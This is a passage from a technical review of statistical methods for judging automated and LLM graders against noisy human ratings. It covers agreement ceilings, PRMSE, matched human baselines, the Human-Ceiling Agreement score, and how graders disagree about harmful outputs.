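Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a limit that allows for both. The perfect judge here predicts the rating that people would give each item on average. To estimate how far the observed averages stray from that, an evaluator takes the variance of the ratings for each item, divides it by the number of ratings, and averages the results over all items. Then

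**rho-Perfect = √(1 − average noise / variance of the items' average ratings)**

Suppose the items' average ratings have a variance of 1. Half the items have ten ratings each, with a variance of 1, so their noise is 0.1. The other half are more contentious and have four ratings each, with a variance of 2, so their noise is 0.5. The average noise is 0.3 and the limit is √0.7, or 0.84.

The square of rho-Perfect should equal the correlation between the average ratings of two similar panels. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters of four datasets into halves and correlating the halves' average ratings. For film ratings, the predicted correlation was 0.734 and the actual one was 0.728. A standard intraclass correlation gave a higher figure, 0.898, probably because the number of ratings per film varied so much. The prediction was least accurate for one of the speech datasets, where it was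 0.258 and the actual correlation was 0.297. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

The limit helps explain why a judge does badly on some kinds of item. One model's predictions of the quality of speech recordings had a correlation of 0.873 with human ratings overall, where the limit was 0.954. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.392. The ratings of those recordings were noisier, but the limit was still 0.701, so noise accounts for only part of the drop.

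### Correcting for the errors directly

Instead of comparing a judge's score with a limit, an evaluator can estimate how far the judge is from the true values. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend a statistic from educational testing called the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. As long as the human errors are random, a judge's mean squared error against human scores is its error against the true scores plus the variance of the human errors. The evaluator can estimate that variance from items that two people scored, as half of their average squared difference, and subtract it:

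**PRMSE = 1 − (judge's squared error − human error variance) / (variance of human scores − human error variance)**

Suppose that human scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.4 is error, and that the judge's mean squared error against them is 0.52. Without the correction, the judge accounts for 1 − 0.52 = 48% of the variance. The correction subtracts 0.4 from both figures, leaving a mean squared error of 0.12 and a true-score variance of 0.6, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.12/0.6 = 0.80. Unlike a correlation, PRMSE also penalises a judge that is consistently one point too harsh.

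Loukina and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores. They scored one system against pairs of simulated raters whose correlations with each other ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. The system accounted for 80% of the variance in the true scores. The uncorrected figure varied from 43% to 71%, depending only on the raters, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. A common adjustment for noisy raters, subtracting the system's agreement with humans from the humans' agreement with one another, ranked some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones.

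Loukina and colleagues recommend estimating PRMSE from at least 1,000 responses with two human scores each, or perhaps 500 if the human scores correlate above 0.65. With 100 such responses and poor raters, some estimates were around 1.6, although the true value can't exceed 1.

### A limit for labels

For labels, the corresponding limit depends on how graders split on each item. If 70% of possible graders would flag a response, no judge can match a randomly chosen grader on it more than 70% of the time. The lowest possible error on an item is therefore 1 minus the share of graders who would choose the most common label. The limit for the dataset is the average of this error over all items.

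Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimates this limit item by item and sets it beside a bound from information theory. Fano's inequality says that if the graders' labels for an item have entropy *H*, measured in bits, and there are *K* possible labels, the probability of error *e* must satisfy

***H* ≤ *h*(*e*) + *e* log₂(*K* − 1)**

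where *h*(*e*) is the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability *e*. With two labels the last term vanishes, and the inequality gives exactly the same limit as the commonest label. With more labels it can be looser. If graders split 60/30/10 over three labels, the least possible error is 40%, but Fano's inequality guarantees only about 36%.

But nobody observes how all possible graders would divide. Evaluators often have only three labels per item, and so few labels tend to make graders look more united than they are. Suppose again that 70% of graders would flag a response. Three graders all give it the same label 37% of the time, and the least possible error is then estimated as 0%. Otherwise they split two to one, and the estimate is 33%. The estimate averages 21%, although the true figure is 30%. With ten graders, the average would be about 29%.

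Other estimators correct for this, for example by using the pattern of labels on other items, but they differ in how much they correct. Inoshita applied several to GoEmotions, a set of online comments with about 3.4 graders each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, using the observed shares without correction gave a lowest possible error of 25.8%, while another estimator gave 39.1%. The classifier being tested was wrong 38.8% of the time, which leaves plenty of room to improve under the first estimate but is slightly below the estimated minimum under the second.

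Some disagreement among graders comes from careless labeling rather than real ambiguity. With and without an adjustment for these slips, the estimated share of the classifier's error that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%. Inoshita considers it safe to conclude only that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable.

The limit also depends on what the judge has to match. If 70% of graders would flag a response, a judge can match one random grader at most 70% of the time and the majority vote of three random graders at most 78% of the time.

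### Mistakes that graders share

All of these corrections assume that graders' errors are independent on any given item. If graders make the same mistakes, their agreement rises without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two graders are wrong on the same 10% of items and right on the rest. They agree with each other on 100% of items, but a judge that is always right agrees with them on only 90%. With a floor of 50%, that judge scores 0.80, while a judge that repeats the graders' mistakes scores 1.

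With two labels, if each grader is wrong on a share *e* of the items and both are wrong on a share *s*, their agreement is 1 − 2(*e* − *s*). A perfect judge's agreement with either grader is always 1 − *e*. With *e* at 10%:

| Items that both graders get wrong | Graders' agreement | Perfect judge's agreement with either | Perfect judge's rescaled score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 90% | 1.25 |
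| 5% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |
| 10% (all errors shared) | 100% | 90% | 0.80 |

Human agreement equals a perfect judge's score only when exactly half of each grader's errors are shared. An evaluator can't tell whether this is true from the labels alone. Split-half tests don't help, because a mistake that every grader makes appears in both halves and looks like part of the true value. Adding more graders who make the same mistake doesn't help either.

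Language models share many mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models that grade other models' answers tend to pass wrong answers they would also have given. Each judge therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most for models from its own company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two different kinds of judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels, because their errors were correlated.

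Agreement among several models is a poor ceiling. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two humans and five models labelled the outcomes of 90 scientific questions. Kappa was 0.60 between the two most advanced models, which came from different companies, but only 0.17 between the humans. Kappa doesn't show whether the models applied the criteria more carefully than the humans or made the same mistakes as each other.

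Shared errors also make a panel of models less useful than its size suggests. If the errors of nine judges correlate at 0.44, averaging their scores reduces error no more than averaging the scores of two independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge outperformed the whole panel because the others' votes were largely redundant.

Humans can come to share errors too, for instance by seeing one another's ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. The experts rated in two rounds, and in the second they could see one another's first-round scores. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise may reflect corrected mistakes and some may reflect conformity, but anyone who bases a ceiling on the second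 round counts both as reliability.

Even a correctly calculated limit applies only to the graders who supplied the ratings. By the square-root rule, a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of about 0.9 with either SummEval panel. Narayanan's largest judge averaged a correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. The crowdworkers agreed well enough with one another, but their ratings depended on which article a summary was about and hardly at all on which system had written it. Unlike random error, a consistent difference like this between graders doesn't average out as the panel grows.

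## Scoring a judge between random and human agreement

A judge can agree with people more closely than they agree with one another, so human agreement does not cap the judge's score. It is still a useful reference point, because evaluators usually want to know whether the judge could replace another person. To find out, they have to score that person the same way as the judge. Often they instead compare the judge with a label pooled from several people, but compare the people with one another.

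This favours the judge, because pooling removes many individual errors. Any two of the earlier graders, who are each right 90% of the time with independent errors, agree on 82% of items, but the majority of three is right on 97.2%. A fourth such grader agrees with that majority on 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028, or 87.8%. If the fourth grader were a judge, an evaluator comparing 87.8% with 82% would conclude that it had beaten the humans. With a floor of 50%, its rescaled score would be 1.18. A judge that was right only 84% of the time would still match the majority on 82% of items and score about 1, although it makes 60% more errors than a human grader.

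The matched human baseline removes this advantage. The evaluator holds out one human, pools the labels of the others and measures how often the held-out human agrees with the pooled labels. The evaluator repeats this for each human and averages the figures. In the example, the baseline is 87.8%, and a judge that is right 90% of the time scores exactly 1.

With four human graders, the evaluator compares each held-out human with a label pooled from the other three, but normally compares the judge with a label pooled from all four. The evaluator can avoid this small mismatch by scoring the judge against the same groups of three.

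Recent papers still make the unmatched comparison between a judge's agreement with a majority label and the agreement among individual graders. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* reports a kappa of 0.73 between its judge and the annotators' majority, and treats the Fleiss' kappa of 0.35 among the four annotators as a ceiling. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, checked three kinds of automatic judgment against the majority label of five experts, on 135 items each. The kappas were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, all within the range for pairs of experts. A judge as good as a typical expert should agree better with a majority of five than with one colleague, so these kappas are compatible with judges that are somewhat worse than the experts.

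### Judges of software engineering work

He and colleagues measured how much the choice of baseline matters on three sets of human ratings:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code, each with three ratings from 1 to 5 for adequacy, conciseness and fluency;
- 400 commit messages (the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code), for which six volunteers rated from 0 to 4 how well each message explained what had changed and why;
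- 124 pieces of Java code, which nine students rated from 1 to 5 for readability.

For each set, they reused the scores of the judge that did best in the original study. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha for ranked ratings and used the median rating as the pooled label. The raw gap is the humans' agreement with one another minus the judge's agreement with the median. The matched gap subtracts the same judge agreement from the matched human baseline. A negative gap means the judge's agreement is higher than the humans'.

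| Criterion and judge | Judge with median | Humans with one another | Held-out human with the rest | Raw gap | Matched gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adequacy of Java summaries, GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 | +0.23 | +0.26 |
| Adequacy of Python summaries, GPT-4-turbo | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Commit message says what changed, GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 | +0.16 | +0.24 |
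| Commit message says why, GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Readability, Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 | −0.05 | +0.12 |

The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures. On the raw gap, GPT-4 seems to beat people at judging whether a commit message gives the reason for a change, and Mistral Large seems to beat them at judging readability. Both models score lower than the human when the human is also scored against a pooled label.

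Matching has little effect on the code summaries because each has only three ratings, so the held-out human is compared with the median of two others, which is hardly less noisy than one rating. He and colleagues recommend at least four graders for this baseline. With fewer, an evaluator can skip pooling, treat the judge as one more grader, and compare the average agreement between a judge and a human with the average between two humans. The humans also led on this measure in all nine comparisons (counting the two programming languages separately), by 0.04 to 0.31, though the lead for readability could have been due to chance.

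Newer models did not reliably do better. He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two methods that combine several ratings from a smaller model. Each agreed with the median more closely than the original judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons.

### Why judges seem to win on disputed items

An overall score mixes items that everyone finds easy with items that divide people. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, therefore sorted items by how far the humans agreed before they compared judges with humans. One of their datasets has five human labels for each pair of sentences, saying whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Over the whole set, Claude 3 Sonnet looked as good as the humans. Sorting the items changed the picture:

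| Items | Share of items | Alpha among humans | Alpha between model and human majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five humans agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model was well ahead on the disputed items but well behind on the clear ones. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings of summaries and in choices between two chatbot answers. They concluded that noisy human labels make a model falsely appear to approximate the human majority, and recommended reporting results separately by level of human agreement.

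Part of this pattern would appear with any judge, including a human one. The two graders who are each right 90% of the time disagree on 18% of items, and their agreement with each other on those items is zero. With two possible labels, a third grader must match one of them on each disputed item, so it agrees with them half the time on these items, whether it is an expert or a coin toss. Elangovan and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulation, where a random labeller seemed to beat the humans when enough of the items were disputed.

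The sorting also makes a third grader look worse on the other 82% of items. The two graders agree on all of these by definition, while a third who is just as accurate matches them on only 89%. Over all items, the third grader agrees with each of them on 82%, as often as they agree with each other. So the 0.83 on unanimous items is weaker evidence against the model than it appears, since a sixth human would also have scored below 1.

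The cause is a selection effect. The evaluator uses the humans' ratings both to decide which items are disputed and to measure how well the humans agree on them. The sorting doesn't use the judge's ratings, so it doesn't force them to agree or disagree.

He and colleagues used two controls to see how much of a judge's lead comes from selection. The first needs at least six graders. Three decide which items are disputed, and the other three supply both the pooled label and the human baseline. The second control holds out one human's ratings, sorts the items using only the remaining graders, and scores the held-out human as if that person were the judge. If that human also appears to beat the other humans on disputed items, a model's lead on those items is not evidence of special ability.

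On the 200 commit messages whose explanation of "why" divided the graders most, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the humans. Against the matched baseline of 0.57, GPT-4's apparent lead fell from 0.24 to 0.06, small enough to be chance. When separate groups of graders were used for sorting and scoring, the lead was 0.03. When GPT-4 was treated as one more grader among six, with no pooling, its lead was 0.07, which was small but statistically significant.

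The disputed code summaries are a more striking case, because matching didn't help at all. On adequacy, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the humans' agreement was close to zero however He and colleagues measured it. The matched lead was 0.43 in both languages. Then they put a human in the judge's place:

| Lead over the baseline on disputed summaries | Java | Python |
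|---|---:|---:|
| Held-out human as the judge | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo, on the same summaries and against the same two graders | 0.26 | 0.30 |

An ordinary human rating appeared to beat human agreement by more than the model's did.

The selection effect explained some, but not all, of the judges' shortfall on clear items. When the held-out human had no part in sorting the items, human agreement on unanimous commit messages fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", but GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower. On the clearer readability items, Mistral Large's shortfall fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

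Sorting by agreement is still useful because a judge that contradicts five unanimous people has probably made a mistake worth checking. But the evaluator can only tell how large a shortfall or lead to expect by using a human whose judgments were left out of the sorting.

### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Tables sorted by agreement are awkward for ranking many judges, and the cut-offs between groups are arbitrary. He and colleagues therefore built a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which compares the judge with individual ratings and needs neither a pooled label nor cut-offs. It starts from three average distances for each item:

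- *C* is the distance between two human ratings;
- *D* is the distance between the judge's rating and a human rating;
- *R* is the distance between a random rating and a human rating.

The random scorer's ratings don't depend on the item, but they have the same overall frequencies as the human ratings. If people gave 40% of all items a 5, the random scorer does too.

A smaller distance means closer agreement, so the subtractions in the rescaling formula are reversed. For one item, the judge improves on the random scorer by *R* − *D*, and a human improves on it by *R* − *C*. The item's rescaled score is (*R* − *D*) / (*R* − *C*).

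This ratio is useless on badly disputed items, where *R* − *C* can be tiny or negative. HCA deals with this by giving each item a weight *w*, which equals *R* − *C* if that is positive and 0 otherwise. It then adds up the weighted improvements before dividing:

**HCA = sum of *w*(*R* − *D*) / sum of *w*(*R* − *C*)**

He and colleagues illustrate the score with three items, each with three human ratings from 1 to 5. All five ratings are equally common overall, so the random scorer picks each one a fifth of the time. The judge gives a 4 to the two items that count.

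| Human ratings | Random distance *R* | Human distance *C* | Weight *w* | Judge's distance *D* | Item's own score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.73 | 2.67 | 0 | not needed | not counted |

For the unanimous item, a random rating is 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0 points from 5, which averages 2. For the item with ratings 4, 4 and 3, the three pairs of humans differ by 0, 1 and 1, so *C* is 2/3. For the item with ratings 1, 3 and 5, the humans differ more from one another than a random scorer would differ from them, so the weight is 0. The numerator is 2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1 = 2.67 and the denominator is 2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67 = 4.44. HCA is 2.67/4.44, or 0.60.

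Without the weights, one item on which the humans disagreed almost completely could lift the judge from well below them to well above. Suppose the judge gave a 3 to the item that split the humans 1, 3, 5, and the evaluator added up the improvements without weights. The judge's total improvement would be 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4, the humans' would be 2 + 0.67 − 0.93 = 1.73, and the score would be 1.38.

Since *w* equals *R* − *C* for every item that counts, the denominator is the sum of the squared weights. HCA is therefore an average of the items' own scores, weighted by *w*², the squared distance between random and human agreement. In the example, the unanimous item counts nine times as much as the one with ratings 4, 4 and 3, so HCA is (9 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5)/10 = 0.60, as before.

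As a result, a judge's HCA depends mostly on items that humans find easy. For "why", the most disputed group contained half of the commit messages but received only 17% of the total weight. For "what", the 8.5% of messages with unanimous ratings received 46%. Depending on the criterion, between 4% and 34% of items had no weight. HCA is therefore a poor measure of how a judge handles borderline cases.

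The weighting also brings back the selection effect, which now lowers the judge's score. The items with the most weight include some on which the humans agreed by chance, and a new grader won't necessarily agree with them on those. If three of the 90% graders from the earlier example form the human panel and the two labels are equally common, only unanimous items have any weight. A fourth grader who is just as accurate matches the panel on 89.9% of those items, which gives an HCA of (0.5 − 0.101)/0.5, or 0.80. An equally accurate new grader scores 0.78 against a panel of two and 0.86 against a panel of six. An HCA below 1 therefore doesn't show that a judge is worse than a human. The simplest remedy is to compute each human's HCA with the other humans as the panel, and compare the judge's score with those.

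### Results and the separation measure

Real panels also agree by chance on how hard an item is to rate, so an evaluator should know how far apart the random and human reference points are. He et al. measure this separation with *S*, the average weight divided by the average distance between humans. In the three-item example, *S* is 0.89/1.11, or 0.80. When *S* is low, human ratings are only slightly closer to one another than to random ratings, relative to how much the humans disagree.

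| Criterion | *S* | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | SE-Jury |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adequacy, Java | 2.30 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Conciseness, Java | 1.19 | 0.29 | −0.32 | −0.42 | −0.97 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.69 |
| Commit message, what | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Commit message, why | 1.30 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Readability | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

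No judge was best throughout. The three newer models were further from the human ratings than random scores would have been on the conciseness of Java summaries, but they had positive scores on Python. A judge can score below 0 by being consistently harsher or more lenient than the humans, even if it ranks the items sensibly. The highest score on "why" was 0.91, for the open-weight model QwQ-32B. GPT-4's 0.87 on "why" may be close to what a seventh volunteer would have scored, since an equally good newcomer to a panel of six gets only 0.86 in the simplified calculation.

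Readability has by far the highest scores and the lowest *S*. Nearly every judge, including several small models, scores close to the human level there because the students agreed so little that this level was easy to reach. The confidence intervals are also wide. Mistral Large's runs from 0.64 to 1.05 and overlaps with those of nearly all the other judges.

### Why a score above 1 is not better judgment

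CodeVisionary's HCA for readability was 1.13, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.28. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a score above 1 here, because the whole interval is above 1. The judge probably agreed with the students more than they agreed with one another, but that doesn't make it a better judge of readability than they are.

The item with ratings 4, 4 and 3 shows why. A judge that gives it a 4 scores 1.5 on that item, because its average distance from the humans is 0.33, while the average distance between two humans is 0.67. Suppose the person who gave it a 3 had noticed a real flaw that the other two missed. A judge that also noticed the flaw and gave a 3 would score only 1.0. A judge gets a higher HCA score for giving the typical rating, whether or not that rating is right.

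Methods that combine several ratings have an advantage on such a measure, because averaging or negotiation tends to remove unusual ratings. Removing them helps if they are mostly mistakes, but hurts if they come from the one grader who read the item carefully. The evaluator can't tell which is true from the ratings alone and needs outside evidence, such as items with a known answer or an expert's review of the items on which the judge and the humans disagree.

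### How easily a rescaled score moves

Every score of this kind divides by the difference between a ceiling and a floor, and the evaluator has to estimate the ceiling from a limited sample. In the first rescaling example, the judge's raw score of 0.71 was rescaled to 0.70, using a floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.80. If the true ceiling is 0.83, the rescaled score should be 0.64, and if it is 0.77, the rescaled score should be 0.78.

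An error of 0.03 in the ceiling is not unusual. The evaluator needs about 680 items graded by two people to reduce the ceiling's 95% margin to that size. With 100 such items, the margin is 0.08, and the rescaled score could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95. Any error in the judge's own score adds to this and has a larger effect than an equal error in the ceiling. Changing the judge's score of 0.71 by 0.03 moves the rescaled score by 0.10.

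An error in the ceiling changes the score more when the ceiling is closer to the floor. A judge at 0.57 with a ceiling of 0.60 also scores 0.70, but an error of 0.03 in that ceiling moves the score to 0.54 or 1.00. A low *S* indicates this problem.

Evaluators can estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing items at random with replacement many times and recalculating the whole ratio, including the ceiling, for each draw. But resampling items doesn't measure how the score would change with different graders, and the choice of graders can matter more than anything else. Narayanan calculated matched human baselines for both groups that rated the SummEval summaries. An expert's correlation with the other experts averaged 0.76, and a crowdworker's with the other crowdworkers averaged 0.62. With a floor of 0, the largest judge's rescaled score is 0.72 with the experts as the reference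 and 0.06 with the crowdworkers.

Even within the expert panel, the rescaled scores depend heavily on the ceiling. The judge's correlation with the experts was almost the same for relevance (0.594) as for factual consistency (0.605), but one expert's correlation with the others was 0.595 for relevance and 0.934 for consistency. After rescaling, the judge scores 1.00 on relevance and 0.65 on consistency, entirely because the experts agreed less about relevance. An evaluator who saw only the rescaled scores might trust the judge most on the criterion the experts agreed about least.

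Differences between ceilings can also reverse a ranking when an evaluator averages scores over several tests. Judges X and Y take two tests, each with a floor of 0.50. Humans agree on 90% of items in the clear test and 70% in the disputed one.

| | Clear test, raw | Disputed test, raw | Raw average | Clear test, rescaled | Disputed test, rescaled | Rescaled average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
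| Judge X | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.50 | 1.00 | **0.75** |
| Judge Y | 0.80 | 0.62 | **0.71** | 0.75 | 0.60 | **0.675** |

Y has the higher raw average, but X has the higher rescaled average. The clear test has 40 points between floor and ceiling and the disputed test has 20, so after rescaling, each raw point on the disputed test counts twice as much. Rescaling therefore gives more influence to tests on which humans agree less, which is the opposite of what most evaluators would want. Dividing a judge's total distance above the floors by the total distance between floors and ceilings avoids this. X then scores 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, and Y scores 0.42/0.60, or 0.70, so Y still leads. HCA also adds before dividing, and its weights further reduce the influence of disputed items.

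### Comparing a judge with one person at a time

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three trained annotators score 1,994 answers to questions as wrong, partly right or right, with the correct answer in view. They gave 54 language models the same task. For their main comparison, they calculated Cohen's kappa between each model and each annotator separately, instead of pooling, and averaged the three values. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801.

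Kappa is already 0 for random agreement, so dividing a judge's kappa by the human kappa of 0.801 gives a score where 1 matches human agreement. The best model, Mixtral 8x22B, had a kappa of 0.813 and would score 1.01. Five of the 54 models exceeded 0.801. But with about 2,000 answers, the standard error of a kappa near 0.8 is roughly 0.01, so a lead of 0.012 could easily be due to chance.

Han and colleagues reported a z-score instead of this ratio. They took a model's average kappa, subtracted the average kappa between humans and divided by the standard deviation of the human values. They called a model "human-like" if its z-score was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. Models first had to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score. Of those that did, the paper counted 23 as human-like and four as super-consistent.

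These labels are less reliable than they sound, partly because three annotators form only three pairs, which is very little data for estimating a standard deviation. If the three pairs agree about equally well, the standard deviation is tiny and a trivial difference becomes a large z-score. The published z-scores are also inconsistent with the human kappa of 0.801. Llama 3.1 70B had a slightly lower kappa, 0.798, but a z-score of +0.61. GPT-4.5 counted as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while a model with 0.804 counted as super-consistent. Han and colleagues explain that the human average used in the z-score varies with the model in the group.

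Han and colleagues offer two explanations for the super-consistent models, which may be filtering out individual human errors or ignoring subtleties that lead people to differ for good reasons. They say their benchmark can't show which explanation is right, and propose testing the models on items whose correct score is beyond dispute.

OpenAI made a similar comparison for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), its test of how well models do professional work. Experts from 44 occupations compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Grading each pair took an expert over an hour on average, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on an item is 1 minus the absolute difference between two verdicts.

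In the figures published in October 2025, the automated grader agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, and two human experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Neither figure uses a pooled label, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader's agreement rate as only 5% below the human rate.

Rescaling makes that shortfall look larger. A coin toss would agree with the experts 50% of the time on average, whatever they decide. With 50% as the floor, the automated grader scores 15.7/20.8, or 0.75. A grader that always preferred the human's work would do better than the coin, because the experts usually preferred it. They judged the human's work better in 52.4% of comparisons even against Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the study, and the weaker models lost more often. If always choosing the human's work agreed with the experts 60%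 of the time across all the models, using that as the floor would lower the automated grader's score to 5.7/10.8, or 0.53.

The average also doesn't show how agreement varied between models, which matters for ranking them. The automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less well with the experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own answers. A grader with this bias could have a respectable rescaled score overall and still rank OpenAI's models too high against their competitors.

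## How graders disagree about harmful outputs

In the running table, graders A and B disagree about 100 of 1,000 responses. The cause could be careless grading or different standards. An evaluator needs to know which, because adding graders averages out carelessness but doesn't settle whether general medical advice counts as harmful.

Graders may disagree because they make random mistakes, differ in how severe an output must be before they call it harmful, or follow different rules. Strictness and rules may also differ between groups of people, such as the young and the old. Most datasets record only one label per grader for each response, which is often too little to tell these causes apart.

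### Random slips

A random slip is a grading error that the same grader might not repeat. For example, a tired grader might notice only the word "forge" in a model's refusal to help a user forge a doctor's note, and mark the response "harmful". The same grader would probably pass the response a week later.

Having graders label some responses twice, without seeing their earlier labels, helps detect slips. If a grader slips on a share *e* of responses, independently each time, the two labels differ on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of them. Two graders with the same standard and slip rate differ from each other just as often. If two graders with the same slip rate differ from each other more often than from themselves, slips alone cannot explain the difference.

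Suppose that A and B each change 6% of their labels on a second look, and that slips are equally likely on every response. If they really hold different views on a share *d* of responses, they will disagree on 0.06 + 0.88*d* of all responses. They disagree on 10%, so *d* is about 4.5%, and slips would explain 57 of their 100 disagreements.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue for measuring graders' agreement with themselves as well as with one another. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) explains that this suits hate speech because people may reasonably disagree about it, but each person should still be consistent. Data on self-agreement is scarce, however. For *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), five team members labelled similar toxic texts and were consistent 86% to 91% of the time on average, depending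 on the labelling scheme. The team was too small for statistical conclusions, and because the texts were only similar, some of the differences in a person's labels may have been justified.

Model judges are easier to retest. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025, *Rating Roulette*) ran three models three times each with identical settings. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its source, alpha between a model's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they compared two chatbots' conversations, even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Neither task was about harm, so the models' consistency may be different for harm labels.

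Taking the majority answer from three runs raised the models' balanced accuracy on the summaries by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, as expected if some of their errors were random. Turning off random sampling makes a model repeat its answers, including its mistakes, so it would pass a retest. But accuracy was slightly lower than in an average single run.

### Differences in strictness

Two graders differ in strictness when they rank responses in the same order of severity but set different thresholds for calling one harmful. Suppose a user asks how to sneak into a concert, and the model says it can't recommend that but mentions that staff rarely watch the side doors. A strict grader would flag this partly compliant answer and a lenient one wouldn't, though both would flag a full plan and neither would flag a plain refusal.

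If two graders differ only in strictness, the strict grader flags every output that the lenient one flags. In the running table, B is the more lenient grader, and A did not flag 20 of the 140 outputs that B flagged. If B's flags had been unrelated to A's, that number would have been 112. A and B therefore differ mainly in strictness, as their value of 0.82 on Safak's score also suggests. Careless mistakes or a difference in rules could explain the 20 exceptions.

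Much of the disagreement in one large set of human ratings was about mild harm. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested eight models on 726 prompts, half of them with images, that were written to elicit harmful responses. Seventeen annotators rated responses from four models in a first phase, and 12 rated responses from those models' successors in a second. They gave 82,256 ratings in total, from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). When annotators disagreed, they were most often one point apart, and the most common split was between 1 and 2 (mildly harmful). Almost no response got a 1 from one annotator and a 5 from another.

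Accidental rating errors could also produce one-point gaps, but the study's statistical model suggests that some annotators really were stricter than others. An annotator one standard deviation stricter than average had about 1.8 times the odds of rating a response harmful. If an average annotator had a 20% chance of rating a response harmful, the stricter annotator would have a 31% chance. The estimate is rough because the fitting procedure did not fully converge.

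With so many disputes between 1 and 2, it matters whether a 2 counts as harmful:

| Model | Ratings of 2 or more | Ratings of 3 or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.1% | 8.2% |

Ford and colleagues report attack success rates close to those in the first column, and conclude that the GPT models became more vulnerable from one generation to the next. But if only ratings of 3 or more count, GPT-5 looks safer than GPT-4o. The change of annotators also makes the comparison harder, because a second panel more willing to call a response mildly harmful would also have raised GPT-5's figure in the first column.

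People and model judges can differ in strictness too. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, had 17 pairs of students rank the responses of three small models to 984 prompts, giving harmless responses a 0. The students found 58% of Mistral's responses harmful, 61% of MPT's and 49% of StableLM's. Three large models that followed the same criteria found fewer. The smallest gap was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which flagged 56% of MPT's responses.

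Atil and colleagues conclude that the large models' ratings aren't on a par with people's. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the large models' agreement was 0.70 to 0.79 with one another but only 0.53 to 0.60 with the students. Experts also ranked the responses to 85 of the prompts. On these, the students agreed with Sonnet (0.67) about as much as with the experts (0.66), but Sonnet and the experts agreed less (0.57). Each pair of students submitted one agreed ranking, so the data can't show how much students would have differed from one another.

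### The line between offensive and hateful
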